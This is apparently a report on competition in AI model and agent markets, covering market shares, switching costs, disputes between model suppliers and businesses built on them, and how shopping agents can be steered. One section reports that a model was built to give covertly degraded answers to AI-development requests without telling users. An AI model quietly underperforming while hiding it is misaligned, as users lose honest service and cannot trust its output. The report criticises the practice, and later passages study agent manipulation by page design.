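A shop can bargain with its agent's supplier if good alternatives exist and switching is easy. The French competition authority reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the agent market in May 2026, which suggests that there are few alternatives. But that share is based on the number of people who use AI assistants, so it is weak evidence about the work agents do for businesses.

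### What the market shares count

The full text of the French opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), takes the 84% figure from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* breaks it down: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), the measure counts unique users across a service's mobile app and website. It therefore counts a person who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a month the same as a person whose agent works all day, and it excludes companies that use Claude only through an API.

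The shares probably also count people twice if they use two assistants. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* puts ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at 662 million and Claude at 245 million. Those numbers fit a total of about 2.4 billion, which is more likely to be the sum of all the services' user counts than the number of separate people. If so, ChatGPT's share can fall without anyone leaving. For example, if 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67%.

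The ranking also depends on the measure. In the first quarter of 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps, and Claude wasn't in the top three.

Claude does much better among businesses. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic took 40% of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that ranking.

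Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) offer a partial check in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They aren't fully disinterested either, since two of the four work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. But their main data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. During 2025, the largest supplier there usually handled 25% to 50% of tokens, and the second largest 15% to 30%. Anthropic peaked at 50% early in the year and Google at just over 40% around midyear. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a large share from both.

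OpenRouter's customers are mostly startups and programmers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) put their spending at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $8.4 billion that Menlo estimated businesses were spending on model APIs by mid-2025. The OpenRouter data support the view that a few suppliers take most of the business, but they cover too small and unusual a part of the market to confirm Anthropic's 40%.

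### The Herfindahl index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. For Menlo's three shares, the index is:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

The remaining 12% of spending would add at most 144 points, if one company had all of it. Sensor Tower's three shares of assistant users give about 3,030 points.

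Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500, and both markets are above that too. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A company with 40% of the market that bought one with 2% would raise the index by 160 points (42² − 40² − 2² = 160). But the guidelines apply only to mergers, so they don't restrict a company that reaches 40% by attracting customers.

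The index doesn't take into account which company holds which share, so a market whose leader changes within two years can score the same as one with the same leader for twenty. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had half of the market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%, and the two have since more or less swapped shares.

A single index for the whole market can also understate how concentrated usage is for a particular task. On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers. Yet translation was one of the cheapest uses, at $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Translators could presumably have switched to many other cheap models, so the most popular one had little room to charge more.

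### Do businesses change suppliers?

Fradkin studied usage on OpenRouter as new models came out in early 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people used its predecessor much less, but their use of rival companies' models did not obviously fall. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models he compared it with, again without visibly taking business from them. Something else could have changed at the same time as a launch, but later work found a similar pattern. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports a finding by Fradkin and his coauthors that demand for new models rarely comes from rival suppliers' customers.

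Much of the change in market shares may therefore come from new business. Use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. A supplier that began with half of the tokens, kept every customer and won no new business would have ended with about 10%, even if its customers found it just as hard to leave as before.

Customers also stayed with Claude when a rival cost less and scored higher on a coding test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% without its extra reasoning, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most popular model in both of the coding apps that Fradkin examined, with Gemini second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for only a few weeks, so some users may not have tried it yet. Fradkin suggests that Claude may be better in ways the test misses, that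 developers may trust the brand, or that coding tools may work especially well with it, though only the last of these is clearly a switching cost.

The evidence on multi-homing is mixed. All four apps that Fradkin studied used several models, but each user may be loyal to a different one. Demirer and colleagues studied individual firms that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did more than 90% of their work with a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on them.

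These figures could overstate or understate multi-homing. Most of the models that Azure customers used came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two of them counts as multi-homing even though it had one supplier. A firm that used OpenAI's models through Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic would seem to have only one supplier. Messer reported a much higher survey figure, with 81% of enterprises running three or more model families. That survey covers larger companies and counts a model family whether the company uses it for half of its work or for one experiment.

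Many customers don't move to the cheapest provider even when switching is technically trivial. On OpenRouter, many companies host the same open-weight models, and a developer can move between hosts without changing models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raised its price by 10% lost only about 10% of its tokens in the short run. It would have lost nearly all of them if customers cared only about price. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and customers might react more strongly over several months.

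Suppliers of closed models, which only they and their partners can offer, rarely cut the price of an existing model. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. A supplier of closed models typically releases a better model at about the same price, so customers gain from competition only if they make the effort to upgrade.

### What it costs a developer to move

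Connecting to another supplier's model is usually the easy part of switching. OpenRouter gives developers one standard connection to all its models and charges a 5.5% fee when they buy credits. The big cloud companies also sell models from many suppliers, but their selections differ. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, in June 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude Opus 4.8, but only Google offered Gemini 3, and Google didn't offer GPT-5.

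Making sure the product still works takes longer. Instructions written for one model may work less well with another, and the new model may use the product's tools differently. The developer has to rewrite prompts, adjust the tool connections and test everything again. If she trained the old model further on her own examples, she may have to repeat that too. Some suppliers forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop a competing model, which limits what she can reuse.

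Suppose a small software firm pays $1,000 a month for a model, and a rival would do the same work for $700. Switching takes 40 hours of rewriting and testing at $75 an hour, so the firm needs ten months of savings to recover the $3,000 cost. The leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months, so by then the firm might want to switch again. A firm that pays $10,000 a month for the same kind of work would save $3,000 a month at the same discount and recover the same switching cost in one month. A better offer can therefore be worth taking for a large customer but not for a small one.

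Customers have to do some testing even when they upgrade to a new version from the same supplier, so an upgrade is a good time to consider a rival. Claude's customers had this opportunity when they moved from version 3.5 to 3.7, and most appear to have stayed with Anthropic, based on the usage data. They may have preferred Claude, or upgrading may have needed much less testing than switching.

The two-person sewing-machine shop can't choose which AI model it uses, because the maker of its customer-service agent picks the model. The shop can change agents, but then it has to set up the new one with the shop's rules and connect it to the shop's stock list and email. Larger firms also have to retrain staff and repeat security checks, and some have signed multi-year contracts.

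### What it costs a consumer to move

Anyone can start using a second assistant in a minute, usually for free. The Autorité de la concurrence finds that individuals and businesses often use several, which limits lock-in. Switching completely is harder because the user leaves behind past conversations and the instructions saved in projects.

Some suppliers now help new users transfer information about themselves from their old assistant. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt asking their old assistant to describe what it has stored about them. They then paste the answer into Claude. Google soon offered something similar in France. This method transfers a description rather than the records themselves, and the old assistant's owner could make it refuse the request. Each transfer is also a one-time copy, so people who use two assistants side by side can't easily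 keep both up to date.

Linked accounts also make switching harder. Companies that answered the authority's consultation said that an assistant built into an office suite often has more direct access to a person's documents, calendar and messages than an outside one. An outside assistant may be able to connect to the same services but do less with them. The user would then lose convenience by switching, even if the new assistant's model were better.

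Many people never choose an assistant, because one comes with a product they already use. Phone makers can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can include Copilot in Word and Excel, and Meta AI is available in WhatsApp.

Some evidence suggests that consumers do switch assistants. Tech Newsday reports that more people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI announced a partnership with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. EMARKETER compares assistants to video streaming, where people often switch between services. But ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May, and someone who uninstalls it can keep using the website.

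People's use of several assistants helps shops mainly if they would shop through more than one. A person might use Gemini for her photos and ChatGPT for everything she buys. Sensor Tower would count her as a user of both, but a shop could reach her only through ChatGPT. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that people may come to favour a single agent as agents take on more services. If they do, today's multi-homing would not protect shops from the competitive bottleneck described earlier.

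### Why entering is easier than growing

The authority concludes that launching an agent is easier than reaching many users. A new company can avoid the enormous cost of training a model by renting one or running an open-weight model. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to train their own, use other companies' models in their assistants.

Agents need users to grow, and established companies can put an agent in front of people without asking them to install anything. One company told the authority that the main obstacle is often access to the places where people would encounter an agent, not model quality. Popular agents also produce more data about what users ask and which answers satisfy them, which helps owners improve their agents. This advantage is weaker in business services, where an agent can learn from the customer's own records.

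Each additional user also costs money. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that a complex agent task costs $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a chatbot's answer in 2023. At that price, a newcomer with one million free users, each requesting ten such tasks a month, would spend $12 million a month. Google can pay for free users with revenue from its other businesses, while a startup needs investors to cover the losses.

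OpenAI and Anthropic show that newcomers can overcome these barriers. OpenAI was first to attract a mass audience. Anthropic reached business customers through partners, including Slack and the three big cloud companies. The lack of a direct network effect also helped both companies, since ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to someone just because her friends use it. But Anthropic now relies on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX for computing power, and each of them owns or has owned competing AI products. A startup that grew the same way today would probably need similar help from its competitors.

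On OpenRouter, the number of companies offering closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers rose to 75. Control could therefore be concentrated even with a large and growing number of agent companies, because many of them may rent models from the same few suppliers.

### Does rapid turnover protect customers?

Ramzanali and Rajan describe a serial monopoly, in which dependent firms may suffer under one temporary leader after another. The more optimistic view is that a supplier that could lose its lead within months has to treat its customers well. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Some of this turnover happened within a single company. In programming, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 gave way to 3.7 and then to 4, before xAI's Grok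 Code Fast 1 took the lead.

Turnover protects existing customers if the supplier must offer them the same terms as new ones. Suppose a supplier charges everyone the same price and spends $10 a month to serve each customer. New customers will pay up to $20, and existing customers will pay up to $30 to avoid switching.

| Market | Existing customers | Possible new customers | Monthly profit at $20 | Monthly profit at $30 |
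|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 100 | 200 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Mature | 300 | 50 | $3,500 | $6,000 |

In the growing market, the supplier earns more by charging $20, so existing customers benefit from competition for new ones. In the mature market, it earns more by charging $30 and giving up on new customers, even if a rival is about to win all of them. It could then lose its lead while still charging its existing customers the higher price. This would be a serial monopoly, and it could not be detected from fast turnover in market shares.

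The market for model access is still much closer to the first row. Closed models have public prices that rarely change, so suppliers' competition for larger and newer customers also gives small customers some protection. This protection is weaker where a supplier can treat customers differently. The largest companies can negotiate their own prices, and a supplier can cut off or slow down one dependent business without worsening its public offer.

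The optimistic view is therefore more convincing today for prices than for access, and it will become less so for prices if growth slows before switching gets easier. Small firms have the most to lose in that case, because the fixed cost of switching is largest relative to their spending.

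## How have AI companies treated the businesses that build on their models?

A model supplier has the most reason to single out a customer that is becoming a rival. The best-documented case is Windsurf, which had five days to replace its direct supply of Claude in June 2025.

### Customers that became rivals

Windsurf's coding agent used Claude by default, and by April 2025 the company had annualised revenue of $100 million, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity that Windsurf bought directly from it.

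In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published by its later owner, Cognition, Windsurf said it had been willing to keep paying. It could buy some access to Claude through other companies, but not enough at such short notice. It therefore stopped offering Claude models to free users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users left for competing coding tools.

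Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, and partly because computing power was scarce, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Later events suggest the sale is a more likely explanation than a wish to favour Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal. On July 14, news broke that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was buying the rest of the company. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Cognition competed with Claude Code just as Windsurf had, so if Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had little reason to give Windsurf access. Anthropic may also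 have had more computing power by then.

Companies often refuse to supply a business that their main rival is about to own, but the short notice Anthropic gave Windsurf is harder to defend. Anthropic could have waited until the sale closed, or given Windsurf a few months to find another source. Even Reddit gave the maker of Apollo a month. Windsurf survived losing access because it already offered other companies' models, while Apollo had no substitute for Reddit's posts.

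Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on July 29, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety, The American Bazaar reports. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also broken its terms of service by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI called its use "industry standard". It said the access had helped with benchmarking and safety improvements, Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, so the dispute was more about what OpenAI's engineers had been doing than about what Anthropic should allow.

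Anthropic may also have hoped to slow down GPT-5. But OpenAI had its own models and didn't depend on Claude the way Windsurf did, so this was an ordinary refusal to help a competitor.

In January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had restricted xAI's use of Claude inside Cursor, the largest independent coding agent. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper, because Anthropic blocked a customer of its own customer. xAI makes its own models, so Anthropic's motive was probably the same as with OpenAI, but this restriction also affected Cursor. A company that builds an agent on Claude can't promise access to every client if Anthropic can block some of them.

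### OpenClaw and the flat monthly fee

In November 2025, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free harness that takes instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. Many people ran it on Claude using an ordinary flat-fee monthly Anthropic subscription. An estimated 135,000 copies were running by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

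That month, Anthropic stopped covering Claude use in OpenClaw under its subscriptions, and said it would soon do the same for all outside harnesses. People could still use Claude there, but they had to pay for each use. Steinberger and investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and got only a week's delay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Anthropic softened the change with a credit worth one month's fee, discounts on usage bought in advance, and refunds for those who asked.

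Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". An agent can work all night without the pauses a person takes. The Next Web reports that heavy users were paying less than a fifth of what the same work would cost through the API, so someone on the $200 plan could use more than $1,000 worth of Claude a month. API prices presumably include some profit, but Anthropic would still lose money on that customer unless its costs were below a fifth of those prices.

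The effect of the change varied widely among small users. The Next Web estimated the cost at $0.50 to $2 a task, so a shop whose agent does ten tasks a day would pay $150 to $600 a month. If it had been on the $200 plan, the result could be anywhere from a $50 saving to a bill three times as high. Some users reported that their costs had risen 10- to 50-fold.

Steinberger didn't think cost was the only reason. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open-source competitors. He had taken a job in February 2026 at OpenAI, which promised to keep supporting OpenClaw.

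The cost argument doesn't fully answer his point, because Claude Code stayed in the subscription. A developer who runs Claude Code all day also uses a lot of computing power, and Anthropic could have set the same limit for every harness. OpenClaw may have been using more computing power than Claude Code for the same work. A harness costs less to run if it lets the model reuse text it has already processed, and Cherny himself contributed improvements that helped OpenClaw do this. But even if OpenClaw was using more, that's a reason to charge for the computing power each harness uses, whoever made it.

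In May, Anthropic partly reversed the change. Paid plans again covered outside harnesses, but through a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Many customers were still unhappy, and some said they were moving to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of Codex free.

Computing costs explain why Anthropic had to limit heavy use, but they don't explain why the limit depended on who had made the harness. Reddit treated Apollo similarly. It had real costs, but it raised the price for outside apps while leaving its own app unaffected. The important difference is that OpenClaw also works with other companies' models, so its users could leave Claude and keep the agent, though they might get worse results. Steinberger originally built OpenClaw around Claude, and The Decoder thought Claude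 probably still handled most of its traffic.

OpenAI's welcome may not last either. Axios expects every supplier to move away from unlimited use eventually, since they all face the same costs.

### Selling against your own customers

Independent coding agents such as Cursor, Windsurf and Replit often run on models rented from companies that sell competing agents. When a reporter asked Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, about competing with customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs".

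Anthropic includes Claude Code in its paid subscriptions, while an independent company that builds on Claude normally pays for every token. Whether that company can survive depends on how many of its customers are heavy users.

Suppose a model supplier and an independent company each sell a coding agent for $200 a month, and each has ten customers. At API prices, a light user's monthly usage costs $50 and a heavy user's costs $1,000. Running the model costs the supplier half the API price. The table leaves out all other costs.

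| Heavy users out of ten | Monthly revenue | Independent company's model bill | Independent company's result | Supplier's cost | Supplier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,450 | $550 profit | $725 | $1,275 profit |
| 3 | $2,000 | $3,350 | $1,350 loss | $1,675 | $325 profit |

In the second row, the independent company loses money at a price that is still profitable for the supplier, even if its agent is as good as the supplier's. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. It can happen without the supplier cutting anyone off or charging different customers different API prices.

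Outsiders can't tell how close the real market is to the second row, because they don't know what it costs Anthropic or OpenAI to serve a heavy user. An independent company can also send easy jobs to cheaper models, and Windsurf lets users choose from more than 20. But until April 2026, subscribers could use Claude through OpenClaw on the same terms as through Claude Code. The new rules ended that equal treatment, which was valuable to outside harnesses whatever Anthropic's reason for ending it.

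The contracts are lopsided too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models confirms that the company's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Customers can still build coding agents on Claude that compete with Claude Code, as independent companies do. But while Anthropic is free to build agents that compete with its customers' agents, a successful agent maker that wants its own model, to avoid depending on a supplier, has to develop it without Claude's help.

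OpenAI has a different conflict of interest because its startup fund has invested in companies that build on its models, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups. That doesn't show it has done so, and Harvey now also uses other companies' models. OpenAI's fund also led the first $8 million investment in Cursor's maker in 2023, before OpenAI began selling today's Codex, which competes with Cursor.

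Google's deal with Windsurf shows another way that a supplier can weaken a customer. Windsurf had been steering its users towards Gemini when Google hired away its chief executive. Ramzanali and Rajan describe such deals as a way to avoid regulators' scrutiny of mergers. Google didn't cut off Windsurf's access to Gemini, but a startup that loses its leaders to a supplier may struggle to remain independent. Cognition soon acquired what was left of Windsurf.

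Model suppliers have also been the weaker party in such arrangements. For several years, OpenAI had to develop its models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also sells GitHub Copilot, a coding agent that competes with OpenAI's. OpenAI failed to buy Windsurf partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect Windsurf's product.

Meta's attempt to keep rival assistants out of WhatsApp resembles the abuses of earlier platforms more than Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf does. A rival assistant could switch from Meta's model to another, but it had no substitute for WhatsApp's users.

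Anthropic appears in many of these cases partly because developers depend on it so much. Axios reports that Claude has been the top choice of the programmers who use agents most, and that Anthropic has struggled to get enough computing power to serve them. OpenAI treated developers more generously in the spring of 2026, but it was trying to win them from Anthropic at the time and might act differently once it had them.

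### Who gets the strongest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model yet in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while only a small number of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic routed certain Fable 5 requests about biology or cybersecurity to an older, weaker model and notified the user when it did.

Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give worse answers to one kind of request without telling the user. If someone asked for help with developing a frontier AI model, such as building the systems used to train it, Anthropic could alter the request or adjust the model's internal workings to make it less helpful. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, published on the day of the release. It estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks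 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), but the restriction could affect a large share of the requests from a company that trains models.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other AI developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI replied that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the release, accepted that Anthropic might be acting partly out of self-interest, but argued that the company was entitled to refuse to help competitors and was wrong to hide the limits.

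Hidden limits could also harm businesses that don't compete with Anthropic. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes training a small model to rank results in his travel app. Companies once left this sort of work to AI labs, and he couldn't tell which uses Anthropic would restrict. If Claude gave him bad advice, he wouldn't know whether the cause was a mistake or a hidden limit. He might waste days on the problem, whereas an open refusal would let him try another model immediately.

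Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days. In Claude's own apps, requests affected by the limits now went to an older model, and the user was told. Through the API, Fable 5 refused them and gave a reason. Secrecy had a plausible safety justification, since a developer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it gets through. But of Anthropic's actions described here, hiding the limits was the most like the secret minimum price that the FTC says Amazon added to its advertising auctions. In both cases, customers paid for a service without knowing about a rule that made it worth less to them.

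Businesses lost access to Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release, because of a government order rather than competition. The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. The government reportedly believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic said the findings didn't justify recalling the model. A business that had moved its work to Fable 5 that week had to move it again, even though Anthropic wanted to keep serving it.

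By November, Anthropic was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to all users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the June models.

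Security explains these limits better than competition does. Anthropic charges the same for both versions, so it doesn't earn more per token by keeping a customer on Fable. It has also been open about how the limits hinder honest researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends sending some biology requests to a weaker model because misuse could be catastrophic. Still, a small biotech firm that can't get approval will have to compete with firms that can. A large company with lawyers and a compliance department will probably find it easier to apply.

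Anthropic's own researchers have the earliest and fullest access to its models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. At 1.9 times, a year's work would take a little over six months. OpenAI and Google can use their own models to speed up their research, so the estimate doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over them. A startup that wants to develop a competing model has no such model of its own, and Anthropic's terms forbid it to use Claude for that work.

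## How can an agent platform steer purchases and charge for access to customers?

An agent platform can leave a shop out of its answers without the shop ever finding out, whereas a business will notice if a model supplier raises its costs or cuts it off. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a refurbished sewing machine under $200, and the two-person shop has one for $190. The platform could affect the sale, or make money from it, at several points.

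| Step | How the platform could favour a seller | How it could charge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks for information | Read some sites and skip others | Sell a place in its product catalogue |
| It selects a few offers | Leave out rivals | Sell sponsored places |
| It orders them and recommends one | Put a partner first | Charge for the top place |
| The shopper pays | Offer quick checkout for some shops only | Take a commission |
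| The platform keeps a record | Use the record to promote its own products | Sell targeted advertising |

Companies do only some of these things today.

### What the agent reads

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, tested where agents look for products. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs. In 350 of them, it posed as customers looking for electronics, household appliances, hotels or transport. In the other 200, it asked for priced offers from French retailers.

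PPC Land reports that ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the first group of questions but cited it in 1.0% of its answers. ChatGPT consulted Wikipedia for 32.0% of the questions and cited it in 3.5% of its answers. Gemini's most common source for these questions was YouTube, at 19.4%. When asked for priced offers, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and the retailer Cdiscount 62.5% of the time.

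A shop that isn't on Idealo might therefore be left out of many of Gemini's recommendations, however good its own website is. But an agent can consult a site without relying on it. For example, ChatGPT may have looked at Reddit and found nothing useful.

The authority warns that its results are not statistically significant, and they may also differ from what shoppers see. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues put 117 real product questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times each, through both the consumer websites and the APIs (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). When they asked the same question both ways within a second, the two versions of ChatGPT had only 12.0% of their displayed sites in common, and the two versions of Gemini 14.8%. The French authority's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the consumer products. But the study also found a gap between reading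 and citing, as ChatGPT's API found an average of 37 pages per answer and cited about three.

Agents also favor some sites over others. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 agent models on tasks such as choosing a product or a hotel. They paired an item from a site the model preferred with one from a less preferred site that met one more requirement. The models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never did so when the better item came from the preferred site. Relabelling an item with a preferred site's name made agents choose it more often. If agents prefer a big marketplace to the sewing-machine shop's own website, the shop may have to keep paying marketplace fees to be chosen at all.

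### Which offers it shows, and in what order

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to measure what influences a shopping agent's choices. They generated about 4,000 pages, each showing eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person.

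All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose from most. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that sold 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner sold about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The results were similar when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position barely reduced the effect.

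To compare these effects, Allouah and colleagues gave each product a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price and rating. In their model, the chance that an agent buys product j is:

P(j) = e^U(j) ÷ (e^U(1) + … + e^U(8))

An "Overall Pick" badge, which is the store's own endorsement, multiplied a product's odds of being bought by about 2.9 when the shopping agent was Claude Sonnet 4. A product with a 10% chance of selling would rise to 24.3% with the badge, or to 42.6% if the agent were Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label, which identifies a product as advertised, would lower a 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

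By the same estimates, a product with that badge could cost 92% more and still sell as often to Claude Sonnet 4, so the shop could charge about $365 for its $190 machine. That estimate is probably too high, because the experiment used fairly modest price changes, but it shows why sellers might pay heavily for an endorsement. The store controlled the page in this experiment, so a marketplace could use the same methods on other companies' agents. An agent platform could also use them when it gives its own model a list of products.

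A platform could also decide a sale by delivering one shop's offer slightly before another's, without changing any ranking that people can see. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents exchange messages with businesses' agents. When three identical businesses made offers, the customers' agents took the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time. The paper puts the advantage of speed over quality at 10- to 30-fold, although in the mildest case the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference.

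A product's position strongly affected what GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose in the mock store, but position in the search results had almost no effect on their choices in Microsoft's market. One possible reason is that agents in Microsoft's market could ask businesses for more information, while those in the mock store had only the information on the page.

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in both experiments, and the details may not carry over. Allouah and colleagues found that a single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller could lose many of its sales overnight because of such an update, even if nobody intended that.

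Some of the models' tendencies hurt small sellers, but others give them a chance. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When the products' specifications were identical, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor could end that dominance with a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars. The sewing-machine shop might manage that, but it would find it harder to compete with claims like "Sold 50k+ units". In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), such claims reduced models' accuracy in choosing products by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

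Sellers can also rewrite their listings to appeal to agents. In the mock store, one AI-written change to a product's description raised its market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model, though most individual changes made no clear difference. This advantage may disappear if all sellers do it. Chu and Hou found that a brand's measured payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 when all brands used the same technique. Brands that didn't use it received no recommendations. Shops could therefore have to pay for constant rewriting to stay visible, even if the platform charges them nothing.

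### The default choice

An agent has more influence over a sale if it recommends one shop than if it lists ten. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products. Gemini did so in 7%, and the AI Overviews in Google's search results in 2%.

ChatGPT's picks varied, however. When the researchers repeated a question, on average only about 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted different names for the same product as different products. This variation spreads sales among more sellers, but it also makes favouritism hard to notice. If the sewing-machine shop asks ChatGPT for a machine and doesn't see its own, it can't tell from one answer whether the platform has demoted it.

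### Paying to be recommended

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026 and expanded them to 31 European markets in August. The ads can appear below answers on the free and cheap "Go" plans but not on more expensive ones, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research suggesting that ads are most common when users ask for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of those sessions.

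Google shows ads above, below and sometimes inside AI Overviews. It takes them from advertisers' existing campaigns and uses its existing auctions. Neither Google nor Microsoft lets advertisers bid separately for places in AI answers, so a shop that thinks those places are worth less than other ad places can't lower its bid for them alone.

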